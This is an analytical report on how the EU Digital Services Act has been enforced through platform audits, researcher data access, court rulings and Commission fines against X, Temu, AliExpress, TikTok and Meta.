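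The auditors' recommendations were also procedural. In at least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs an extra risk assessment. None of these auditors told the company that a particular feature should have had one. Doing so would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact". A year later, Google again replied to recommendations on Article 34(1), though not necessarily the same ones.

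The auditors' failings are partly excusable because the duties were new and nobody had set benchmarks for them. If an auditor had invented its own threshold for acceptable election risk, the company could have challenged it. But the lack of benchmarks doesn't explain why auditors failed to point out missing evidence. FTI didn't need an official threshold to notice that X had halved a risk score without giving a reason.

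### No opinion on algorithms

In its YouTube audit, EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on how the platform's algorithms are designed, run or monitored. It explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. EY's other audits, KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel calls these disclaimers a "white flag" and argues that the possibility of errors and biases is a reason to investigate.

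The statement may only mean that EY was not certifying the software as a whole, since EY also wrote that it had examined algorithms as far as it needed to judge compliance. That limit is reasonable for some duties. For example, EY compared YouTube's code and documentation with its public explanation of the recommender, which it could do without judging whether the ranking is harmful. But an auditor that takes no position on a recommender's design has little basis for judging whether the company properly examined how that design influences systemic risks, as Article 34(2) requires.

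In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how auditors handled duties that depend on algorithms. They compared EY's first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. For each platform, they coded the methods, evidence and conclusions on three subjects.

| Subject | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| User control over recommendations | Compared results before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option was available and easy to find | Could not confirm that the settings worked throughout the period |
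| No profiled advertising to minors | Reported that age classification was reasonably accurate, without figures | Accepted the age users had stated | Related duty to protect minors left without a conclusion |
| No advertising based on sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on contracts making others responsible for the data | Tested a block on forbidden keywords |

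The same legal duty led to quite different checks. YouTube's before-and-after comparison is the most informative check on user control, although EY did not report how much the recommendations changed. On Facebook, a switch that had no effect could have passed the check. None of the checks on sensitive data would reliably catch indirect targeting, such as an advertiser reaching people with depression by selecting harmless-looking interests they tend to share.

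Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive conclusions for claims that had no supporting figures. If this pattern is typical, companies benefit when their auditor is less candid. But four reports by two firms are too few to show that it is typical, and the researchers saw only the public versions, which may not describe everything the auditors did.

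A more basic difficulty is that these methods come from financial auditing and usually test a system at one moment. The auditor inspects documents, watches a procedure, asks staff, obtains confirmation from third parties or repeats a calculation. A single test works for an approval procedure that changes only when somebody revises it. But a recommender keeps learning from new data, so findings from March may not hold in June. A chatbot would raise the same problem if its developer replaced the underlying model every few months.

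The company's explanations can be unreliable too. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research using TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok told these accounts that it had recommended 34% of the videos it showed them because "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who compared such explanations only with TikTok's documentation could easily have missed the error.

### Testing with simulated users

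Solarova and colleagues propose adding "algorithmic auditing", in which the auditor simulates users and records how the platform responds. The auditor starts with a question, designs user profiles and actions to answer it, has software or human testers carry them out, and checks the results for the suspected behaviour.

Their example concerns the ban on advertising to minors based on profiling.

1. The auditor creates two groups of simulated users, aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25. They have the same mix of interests, genders and EU countries.
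2. Each user searches for and watches videos on one interest, such as beauty, gaming or fitness, to build up a viewing history.
3. For 20 days, each user spends up to an hour a day on the platform, while the auditor records the advertisements.
4. The auditor compares how many advertisements match each user's interest. If the number for minors is not significantly lower than for adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

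Solarova and colleagues have not carried out this test, and its last step needs work. A platform that had done nothing wrong could fail because a test with too few users might find no significant difference. In a large test, if 60% of adults' advertisements and 40% of minors' matched their interests, the difference would be significant and the platform would pass, even though it might still be profiling minors.

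A third group, of simulated minors with no viewing history, would help show whether viewing history affects the advertisements minors see. If 10% of this group's advertisements were about beauty, compared with 40% for minors who had watched beauty videos, the viewing history would be the likely cause of the difference. Both groups would have to watch the same videos while the auditor records the advertisements, because a platform may show a beauty advertisement next to a beauty video without profiling anyone.

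Even an improved version would test only users who give their true age. Covering a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 requires a separate test, in which the simulated user behaves like a teenager but registers as an adult.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Researchers design the profiles by hand, so the profiles cover few of the ways people use a platform and don't behave much like real users. The method needs separate software for each platform, and earlier audits of this kind have been hard to replicate. It also can't assess a company's governance or complaint handling, so Solarova and colleagues recommend it as an addition to conventional audits. It would be most useful for duties where the platform's behaviour matters more than its paperwork.

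### Disclosures and corrections

The audits have still produced some useful information. They disclosed companies' own benchmarks, such as Facebook's threshold for frequent offenders, and showed where a benchmark was missing. For example, platforms must decide on reports from trusted flaggers "without undue delay". Facebook had not defined that phrase for these reports, although it had set a time limit for users' complaints. Regulators can then question a benchmark or ask why there isn't one.

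Companies also corrected some procedures during the audits. The best-documented case is X's "Conversations" recommender, which orders the replies under a post. In workshops with X's staff, FTI found that Conversations, unlike X's other recommenders, had no option without profiling. X said that it had already noticed the gap and was preparing an update. The update, released on 9 August 2024, two weeks before the audit period ended, let users choose to see replies in chronological order. FTI saw the option working but had no time to test it thoroughly. It gave X a positive conclusion with comments, and said in its summary that X should make it clearer how to switch on such options. A year later, BDO passed X on the same duty.

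Because X had already been planning the update, the audit may only have sped it up. FTI's influence is clearer in a smaller case. A platform that cannot supply the data a researcher has requested may ask the regulator to amend the request, but must suggest an alternative. According to the audit report that X published, FTI noticed that X's internal instructions did not mention this requirement, and X added it. Nobody had yet made such a request, so the correction had no immediate effect, but it could later keep a researcher from being refused without an alternative.

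X made both changes willingly, and neither threatened its business. It refused the recommendations that would have required it to examine its ranking and measure the effect of its safeguards. Following the European Commission's fine of December 2025, an external auditor will conduct another audit to check the improvements X has promised to its advertising archive and to researchers' access to public data. This time, according to the Commission, X must fully implement any recommendations that result.

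## How researchers obtain platform data

Auditors relied heavily on documents and explanations from the companies they audited. Independent researchers could check those explanations against records of what users saw, but the companies hold the records. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires designated services to share data with regulators and vetted researchers, and to share data that are already public with a wider group of researchers.

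### Who can see what

Regulators have the widest access. The Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where a company has its EU base can demand the data they need to check whether the company complies with the Act. They can also make the company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, a duty Peers lists among the special duties of designated services. A regulator could ask the company behind the imaginary video app which signals lead the ranking to show a teenager another diet video, and what the company's own tests found. The public may never see the answers, because regulators are allowed to use the data only to supervise the company.

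Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can obtain non-public data if a Coordinator approves their project. For example, they might learn how often the app recommended each diet video to users under 18. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask the company directly for public data from its service, such as posts, likes and follower counts. The company must provide access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. Researchers who want only public data don't need to belong to a research institution.

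Researchers need a right to public data because one person can read perhaps a few hundred posts a day, and a study of an election campaign may need millions. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that platforms drastically limit research when they block automated collection. Even complete public data would reveal little about the recommender system. For example, a researcher may see that a candidate's video has two million views without learning how many came from recommendations and how many from the candidate's followers.

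### An application for TikTok data

The Commission's delegated act on data access, which is separate from its rules on audits, sets out the procedure for requesting non-public data and entered into force on 29 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe one of the first applications, which they made with a third researcher. They wanted to know how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for content that users had reported, TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules, and data on videos shared outside the platform. They also asked for some public posts that they could not reliably get through TikTok's research API.

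Applicants first have to find out what data a company has. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), companies should publish catalogues of their data, especially data on the risks identified in their yearly assessments and on their mitigation measures. A company that had never examined diet videos might therefore leave the relevant data out of its catalogue. Researchers may still request data that a catalogue omits, but they have to guess that the data exist. In a September 2026 talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said the catalogues were underdeveloped and highly superficial, as reported by Bruns in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

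The applicants must then meet seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page by Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, summarises:

- They belong to a research organisation.
- They are independent of commercial interests.
- They have disclosed their funding.
- They can keep the data secure and confidential.
- They need the data and the time frames they have requested, and the request is proportionate.
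- Their project concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against those risks.
- They will publish the results free of charge.

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied through the Commission's online portal on 28 October 2025, the day it opened. The researchers worked at two Dutch universities and chose to apply to the Dutch Coordinator. The Coordinator assessed the application and forwarded it to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. The team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion, and the Irish regulator made the decision under Irish law.

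A Coordinator has 80 working days to approve or refuse an application, and can take longer if it gives reasons. Coimisiún na Meán refused this one on 19 February 2026, finding that the team had not sufficiently shown that it met five of the seven conditions: its affiliation, its independence, its data security, the need for the data and time frames, and how it would publish results without exposing personal data. The other two conditions concern funding and the link to systemic risk, so the regulator apparently accepted that paid political content on TikTok was a proper subject.

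The problem with affiliation was that the team had sent documents in languages other than English and Irish, the only two Coimisiún na Meán accepts. Goanta and Iamnitchi call this an oversight and take much of the blame for the refusal. They had treated the application like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure that also needed their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. But they had also applied before the regulator published its guidance for applicants, which MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the day after the refusal.

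The security objections were probably harder to fix than the document's language. But a quick check in the first week could have found the language problem, which the team did not learn of for almost four months. Weller described Coordinators discussing applications with researchers over several rounds, so regulators may have become more forthcoming since then.

### From approval to delivery

If Coimisiún na Meán had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the deadline and the conditions of access. An overview of the request would also have appeared on the portal, so that other researchers could learn from it.

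TikTok could then have asked for changes only on the grounds that it did not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It would have had to propose another way of giving access. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that commercial considerations should not automatically block a request, but may justify stricter security. If a company claims not to have the data, for instance because it encrypts them, the Coordinator should also be able to check that claim.

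A company that disagrees with the Coordinator can ask for mediation. The Coordinator may decline to take part, and it keeps the power to decide on the changes.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse the application | Coordinator where the company is based | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
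| Mediate, if both agree to it | Independent mediator | Limit set by the Coordinator |
| Provide the data | Company | Reasonable period set in the request |

According to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*, the stage for changes takes at most 30 days. With the 80 working days, the process can take about 20 weeks before mediation starts or the data is delivered, so researchers who apply when an election campaign starts are unlikely to have data before the vote.

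The company can deliver less sensitive data as files or through an API. For more sensitive data, the Coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. The company should also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. A column labelled "views", for example, is of little use unless researchers know whether it counts a video that someone scrolled past in half a second. Companies may restrict which analytical software researchers use only if the Coordinator's conditions say so.

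### Applications and approvals

Researchers had planned to use Article 40(4) heavily. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) collected 116 responses between March and May 2025. Of the respondents, 103 expected to submit a total of 602 applications within a year of the procedure opening, including 448 in the first six months. The numbers are high partly because researchers must apply separately for each service.

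By 19 May 2026, more than six months after the procedure opened, Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The total was about a ninth of what the survey's respondents alone had expected to submit by then. The survey had spread through research networks, so it probably attracted unusually keen respondents, and Coimisiún na Meán called the figures indicative, but the gap is still large. Some respondents may have been waiting for guidance or money, since 58% had named funding as a barrier and 47% the application process.

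None of the applications had succeeded by 16 September 2026, according to Weller's talk. By then the usual limit of 80 working days had passed for nearly all 49, so unless the applicants withdrew, Coordinators must have refused the applications, extended the deadline or missed it. There is no public breakdown of these outcomes. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note written after the Irish guidance appeared, mentions one reported refusal in Ireland. Because no application had been approved, companies had no reasoned requests to contest, and the rules on amendments and mediation were still untested.

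Researchers have been requesting public data for longer, and the results vary widely by platform. Of the 116 researchers in the Irish survey, 27 had already applied through a company's own access programme. Two received everything they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing. X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024, according to Marsh and Seiling. Bruns reports tracking by Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute and others in which X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

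TikTok's approval rate is a poor measure of whether the data were usable. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe its research API as incomplete and buggy, so they requested public posts through the much slower procedure for non-public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

### Google's AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy organisation, also applied in the first week of the new procedure. It wants to study AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that people who read a summary may never visit the sites that supplied the information, which could deprive news organisations of the readers they need to survive. In tests in September 2025, several Overviews named Olaf Scholz as Germany's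 chancellor, months after he had left office.

In a request to the German Coordinator, AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the Overview. An outsider can record whether an Overview appears and what it contains, but only Google can measure what all its users do next. AlgorithmWatch had filed an earlier request, about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, on 17 February 2024, the day it expected Article 40(4) to take effect. The delegated act came 20 months later, long after those elections.

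No findings from the Overviews request are public. No Coordinator had approved any application by mid-September 2026, so AlgorithmWatch could not have received the data through this procedure by then.

The figures alone might not show whether Overviews reduce clicks. Suppose users click on a website after 8% of searches with an Overview and 20% of searches without one. Overviews might appear mostly for simple questions, such as the height of a mountain, after which few people would have clicked anyway. Google could measure the effect much better with an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. If two groups made similar searches and only one saw Overviews, the difference in clicks would show the summaries' effect. Coimisiún na Meán notes that vetted researchers may request the results of such tests.

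### What internal experiments can reveal

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), which predates the Digital Services Act, shows how much an internal experiment can add. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter (now X), used a long-running experiment on the platform's main feed. Twitter had kept a randomly chosen group of users, with nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. The researchers compared this group with users whose feeds Twitter personalised.

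They measured how many people in each group saw posts by elected politicians from seven countries. If 20 of every 1,000 people with personalised feeds saw a politician's posts, compared with 10 of every 1,000 with chronological feeds, the amplification was 100%. In six of the seven countries, personalisation amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. They found no evidence that Twitter amplified the far left and far right more than moderate parties.

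Twitter had a record of what each user saw and had assigned users to the two feeds at random, so the researchers could attribute the difference to personalisation rather than to the kind of people who prefer a chronological feed. An outside test with simulated users could not have measured this difference, because a few hundred invented profiles can't reproduce the habits of millions of people.

The experiment doesn't explain why the right gained more. One possibility is that its posts attracted more replies and the ranking rewarded replies. The study also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A record of what people saw can show how a recommender influenced exposure, but to measure persuasion, researchers would also need to ask people about their beliefs before and after they saw the posts.

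Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no control over the service, so an independent team could not use it to order a new experiment like Twitter's. The team couldn't, for example, make a platform switch off personalisation for a random tenth of its users. Researchers can request the results of tests the company has already run, but companies usually run tests to improve their products. A video company may have measured precisely how a new ranking affects viewing time but not how it affects teenagers' body image, so it would have no body-image results to give researchers.

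Researchers can partly get round this by recruiting volunteers to donate their viewing histories, answer questionnaires or install software that rearranges their feeds. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the platform's ranking keeps changing during the study.

### Court rulings on public data

Researchers have had more success enforcing their right to public data. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), the group that tested chatbots' answers about elections, took X to court in Berlin twice.

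DRI's first case, in 2025, sought data from X on discussion of elections in Germany. The regional court initially ordered X to provide the data but lifted the order after a hearing in May, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. The court accepted that DRI could rely on the Act but found that the case was not urgent enough for a temporary order because DRI had waited too long. German courts generally expect applicants for such orders to act within a month or two.

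DRI then asked for data on Hungary's election of 12 April 2026 and set X strict deadlines. When X refused, DRI sued again, but a different judge at the same court ruled that Berlin's courts had no jurisdiction. On 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin overturned that decision. It ordered X to provide access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June.

*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains the ruling from the winning side, as its writers work for DRI and the legal group that supported it. People must normally sue a company where it is based, which for X is Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The court applied an exception for torts, which are civil wrongs outside a contract, to X's refusal, so DRI could sue in Berlin. It also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves,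 without waiting for the Commission to act.

X had argued that only individuals could be researchers, that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims, and that its data protection measures were inadequate. The court rejected all three arguments. On data protection, it noted that DRI had adequately described how it would secure the data and limit access to authorised staff. Elon Musk responded that X was making its algorithm public and that he was "not sure what more they want", according to The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*. But DRI wanted data about posts, including how many people they reached, which a ranking system's code doesn't contain.

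The ruling does not bind other courts, even in Germany. Peers wrote in October 2026 that the courts had not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act against companies. DRI had wanted access from 1 January, but the court's order left it less than eight weeks before the vote. The ruling also does not help applicants who are refused non-public data, because their dispute is with the regulator.

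The Commission has interpreted Article 40(12) broadly too. In its December 2025 decision fining X, partly over researchers' access, it concluded that platforms may not reject applicants for public data merely for being based outside the EU or lacking an institutional affiliation. It also rejected X's ban on scraping (using software to collect data directly from web pages). Researchers who meet the conditions may scrape public data without asking first, although a platform may still detect and block them.

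Marsh and Seiling report that X also argued that studies of how bad actors use its service were not about systemic risk. In X's view, systemic risk concerned the "structural and operational" characteristics of its systems. Yet X's own risk assessment had defined systemic risk mainly in terms of bad actors. The Commission held that research on either subject can qualify.

### Privacy, secrecy and delay

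Companies have some reason to worry about privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. In the Irish survey, 34% of researchers expected to request data that directly identify people, and 53% expected to request individual records with names replaced by codes. The codes offer limited protection, because a list of watched videos can identify someone who often watches clips from one village and one school. Yet only 39% of researchers had access to a secure processing environment. The number who thought an API would suit their research was twice the number who thought a secure environment would.

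The privacy argument is much weaker for public data. According to Marsh and Seiling, X's researcher access was equivalent to a package it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month or more. If X considered the data safe enough to sell to customers, it is hard to see why a university would pose a greater risk.

Trade secrets and security deserve more weight when researchers ask how a ranking or moderation system works. Spammers could use a detailed description to evade detection, and competitors could use it to copy the system. A confidentiality agreement or a secure environment can reduce these risks, but it also makes the research harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that if only one team is allowed to see the data, other scientists can't reproduce its results, and that some findings may be too sensitive for an ordinary journal article.

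Researchers complain of delay, cost and unusable data, and the evidence supports all three complaints. The companies are largely responsible for the problems with public data. X had no process for assessing applications during the first five months of the duty, and later mentioned only three employees who worked on them part-time. For non-public data, public authorities caused most of the delay until September 2026. The Commission put the rules in place 20 months later than researchers had expected, and the Coordinators had not yet approved a project. The companies contributed mainly through their poor catalogues.

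Applying is harder for small institutes, which may have neither the lawyer nor the security specialist that a large university can assign to an application. Researchers also face personal risks. In the Irish survey, 43% of researchers feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that a committee of the US House of Representatives published the unredacted names of European disinformation researchers.

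Coordinators could shorten the wait by fitting their checks more closely to the risk of the data requested. Coimisiún na Meán already accepts that anonymous totals may carry less risk than personal or commercially sensitive data. AlgorithmWatch could probably use such totals to answer its question about how many people click through to websites, so a request for that data should need far less scrutiny than one for the viewing histories of a million teenagers.

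## How the Commission investigates and penalises weak risk assessments

The European Commission can penalise a company for a poor risk assessment, whereas auditors can only recommend changes and researchers can only publish what they find. By July 2026, the Commission had fined three companies under the Digital Services Act, two of them for misjudging their own risks. It was also using the same duties to challenge features that keep people scrolling.

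### From a request for information to an action plan

The Commission can gather evidence before it formally opens a case. According to the Council of the EU's copy of the Act, it can ask a company for information through a simple request or a binding decision. A company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine, but a misleading answer to either kind can lead to a fine of up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover. The Commission can also inspect premises, copy records, interview people who consent, and order a company to explain its algorithms.

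The Commission can also question the company's auditors. Audit firms have declined to judge compliance with duties under investigation because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. But auditors may also have evidence the Commission needs, and they will have little to provide if they stop testing compliance.

AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, has been through nearly every stage of the procedure. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026), the Commission sent it formal requests in November 2023 and January 2024, and opened proceedings on 14 March 2024. Opening proceedings means only that the Commission suspects a breach, but national regulators then lose their power to pursue the same matter.

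If the evidence supports the suspicion, the Commission issues preliminary findings that explain the suspected breach and the changes it has in mind. The findings are still allegations, and the company may examine the evidence and reply. The European Board for Digital Services also gives its view. AliExpress received preliminary findings on 18 June 2025 about its handling of the risk of illegal products.

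During proceedings, a company can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and that part of the case closes. The Commission can reopen it if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the facts change materially. AliExpress settled most of the other concerns this way on the day it received the preliminary findings. Its commitments run for five years, and an independent "Monitoring Trustee" reports on them to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*.

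If the Commission confirms a breach and the company has not offered acceptable commitments, it issues a non-compliance decision. It can then fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if the breach was intentional or negligent. If the owner of the imaginary video app had a turnover of €10 billion, the fine could reach €600 million. If the owner then ignored the decision, the Commission could add a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million, for each day of delay.

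A company that has breached the special duties for designated services must also submit an action plan. The Board has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether it is sufficient. AliExpress's plan was due on 20 October 2026, so a decision should follow by about 20 December.

The action plan must include an independent audit of the corrections and name the auditor and the method. The Commission can reject an insufficient plan, so it can influence the design of this audit before it begins. It has no comparable influence over an individual yearly audit.

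### The three fines

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, not over its risk assessment. The check marks once showed that the company had verified who was behind a prominent account, but X now sold them to anyone. Regulators called this a deceptive design practice that could expose users to scams and manipulation, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

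This is the only one of the three fines that punishes a company for misleading its own users by design. But the ban on deceptive design doesn't apply to search engines, so a case about manipulation by ChatGPT would more likely rely on the duties to assess and mitigate risk.

The Commission fined Temu, another Chinese marketplace, €200 million in May 2026 for its risk assessment. In preliminary findings in July 2025, the Commission said that Temu's October 2024 assessment had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. It compared the assessment with a mystery shopping exercise, in which testers shopping as ordinary customers would were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics.

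The Commission backed Temu's action plan in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). Three weeks later it issued new preliminary findings, this time about Temu's safeguards. Its notice of 17 November, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, describes ineffective product checks, weak moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. A company can therefore face one case for misjudging a risk and another for doing too little about it.

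AliExpress received the largest fine so far, €550 million, in July 2026, and no later fine appears to have followed by early December. Cyprus Mail lists several faults that the Commission found in its assessments from 2023 and 2024:

- AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough moderators for the volume of products they had to review.
- It had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products.
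- It had relied on a single quantitative measure, which did not properly show whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing or returning in similar forms.
- It had not properly assessed how its recommendations and advertising could spread such products.

The Commission also ran its own tests. It found that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products to shoppers before removing them, and that large numbers remained available despite moderation. Some stayed on sale for weeks after AliExpress had identified them. Sellers could avoid stricter checks by putting a product in the wrong category, and shops that AliExpress had penalised could keep trading.

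The tests mattered because a poor measure can make an ineffective safeguard look successful. For example, a marketplace that counts only removals could report deleting 10,000 listings for unsafe toys even if sellers had reposted 9,000 of them under new names.

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). The German broadcaster DW reported that AliExpress plans to appeal.

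### What AliExpress's auditor could have found

AliExpress's first audit and the Commission's decision both cover roughly the year from August 2023. The auditor issued a disclaimer of opinion on the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Commission later found serious breaches of both duties.

| Question | First audit | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Did AliExpress assess its risks properly? | No conclusion | No |
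| Did it take effective measures? | No conclusion | No |
| When did the public learn the answer? | It got none in the 2024 report | June 2025 as an allegation, July 2026 as a decision |

An auditor could have found much of this. It was entitled to access AliExpress's data and staff, so it could have compared the number of moderators with the number of products awaiting review. It needed little more than the assessment itself to see that the company relied on one measure, and X's auditor noticed a similar fault in the same round. Testing whether a seller could list a toy in the wrong category would have taken more work, but it would not have required knowledge of the Commission's file.

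The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditor, because the Commission had more than two years, information from third parties and evidence of breaches that continued until at least June 2025. AliExpress may also overturn parts of the decision in court. But if the auditor had reported even the staffing problem, the public would have known about it in late 2024, roughly seven months before the preliminary findings.

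The commitments covered other duties, so they did not fill this gap. Jahangir reports that the Commission found the commitments lacked measurable targets and external verification. That is odd, given the Monitoring Trustee, unless the criticism was about how much they could help manage the risk of illegal products. Either way, a company can settle most of a case and still be fined over its most important part.

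### Features that keep people watching

The Commission's cases on addictive design concern lawful products and mostly lawful content, so a breach is harder to recognise than an illegal toy. By early December 2026 it had published preliminary findings in three of these cases, and none had led to a fine.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its design, including infinite scroll, automatic playback, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system, could harm users' physical and mental well-being. The Commission argued that these features can put people on "autopilot" by constantly rewarding them with something new, and cited research linking this to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control.

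The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded evidence such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and the litigation documents that KGI reviewed show that TikTok's own teams had also doubted the tools. The Commission thought parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings categorically false.

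In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

The third case, published on 6 November, concerns what TikTok's "For You" feed recommends. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. A "rabbit hole" forms when someone watches a few videos about sadness or body image and the feed shows them more and more of the same. The Commission says the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" (quoted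 in Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026).

TikTok had identified some of these issues in its own risk assessments, but the Commission preliminarily found that the company had failed to analyse them properly or set adequate safeguards. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

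The rabbit-hole case is the closest of these to manipulation by AI. TikTok's feed can make a teenager feel worse about their body without anyone at the company intending it, if the feed treats watching a video as a sign that the user wants more like it. The effect is strongest for people who find the subject hard to look away from. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations could develop the same fault.

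TikTok could fairly reply that people who watch weight-loss videos often want more of them, and that second-guessing their interests would be paternalistic. Whether this is right depends on whether people would choose the same videos on reflection, which viewing time alone can't show. One experiment that could help would be to ask some users each week which subjects they want to see less of, then check whether the feed had been showing them more of those subjects.

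Under Article 34, the Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok's feed harmed a particular teenager, only that TikTok failed to assess a foreseeable risk properly, so it can bring a case even where the science is unsettled. But a company could in principle meet the duty to assess risks by writing a better assessment, so the finding on safeguards matters more to users.

### Scam advertisements and Grok

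Companies might conclude that leaving a risk out of the assessment is safer than describing it and failing to fix it, because the Commission can use the description as evidence against them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, uses Meta's own reports as evidence. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four yearly assessments for Facebook and Instagram.

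The Commission found that millions of such advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who seemed to have made money from an investment. The Commission considers that Meta did not study these tactics enough, failed to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. It wants Meta to verify advertisers, train its reviewers, exchange warnings with banks and base its assessments on the best available evidence.

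*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three yearly reports mentioned or assessed its chatbot, Grok, as a risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to undress and sexualise real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X had classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item" and judged its controls sufficient.

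Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. The argument seems strong, since people could both make and spread the images on X. The Commission is still investigating Grok, and Vergnolle wants it to set clear limits on which integrated products a company may leave out of its risk assessment. The Commission's decision would also affect whether OpenAI must assess ordinary ChatGPT conversations that don't involve a web search.

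If the Commission penalised companies only for risks they had written down, their lawyers would have good reason to list fewer risks in the next assessment. Penalising omissions too would reduce that incentive.

### Slow cases

Critics complain that cases take too long, and the dates support them.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Months between | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency and check marks | December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 | €120 million |
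| Temu, risk assessment | October 2024 | July 2025 | 9 | €200 million |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | 15 | €550 million |
| TikTok, addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | 24 | None so far |
| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | 26 | None so far |
| Facebook and Instagram, scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | 31 | None so far |
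| TikTok, rabbit holes | February 2024 | November 2026 | 33 | None so far |

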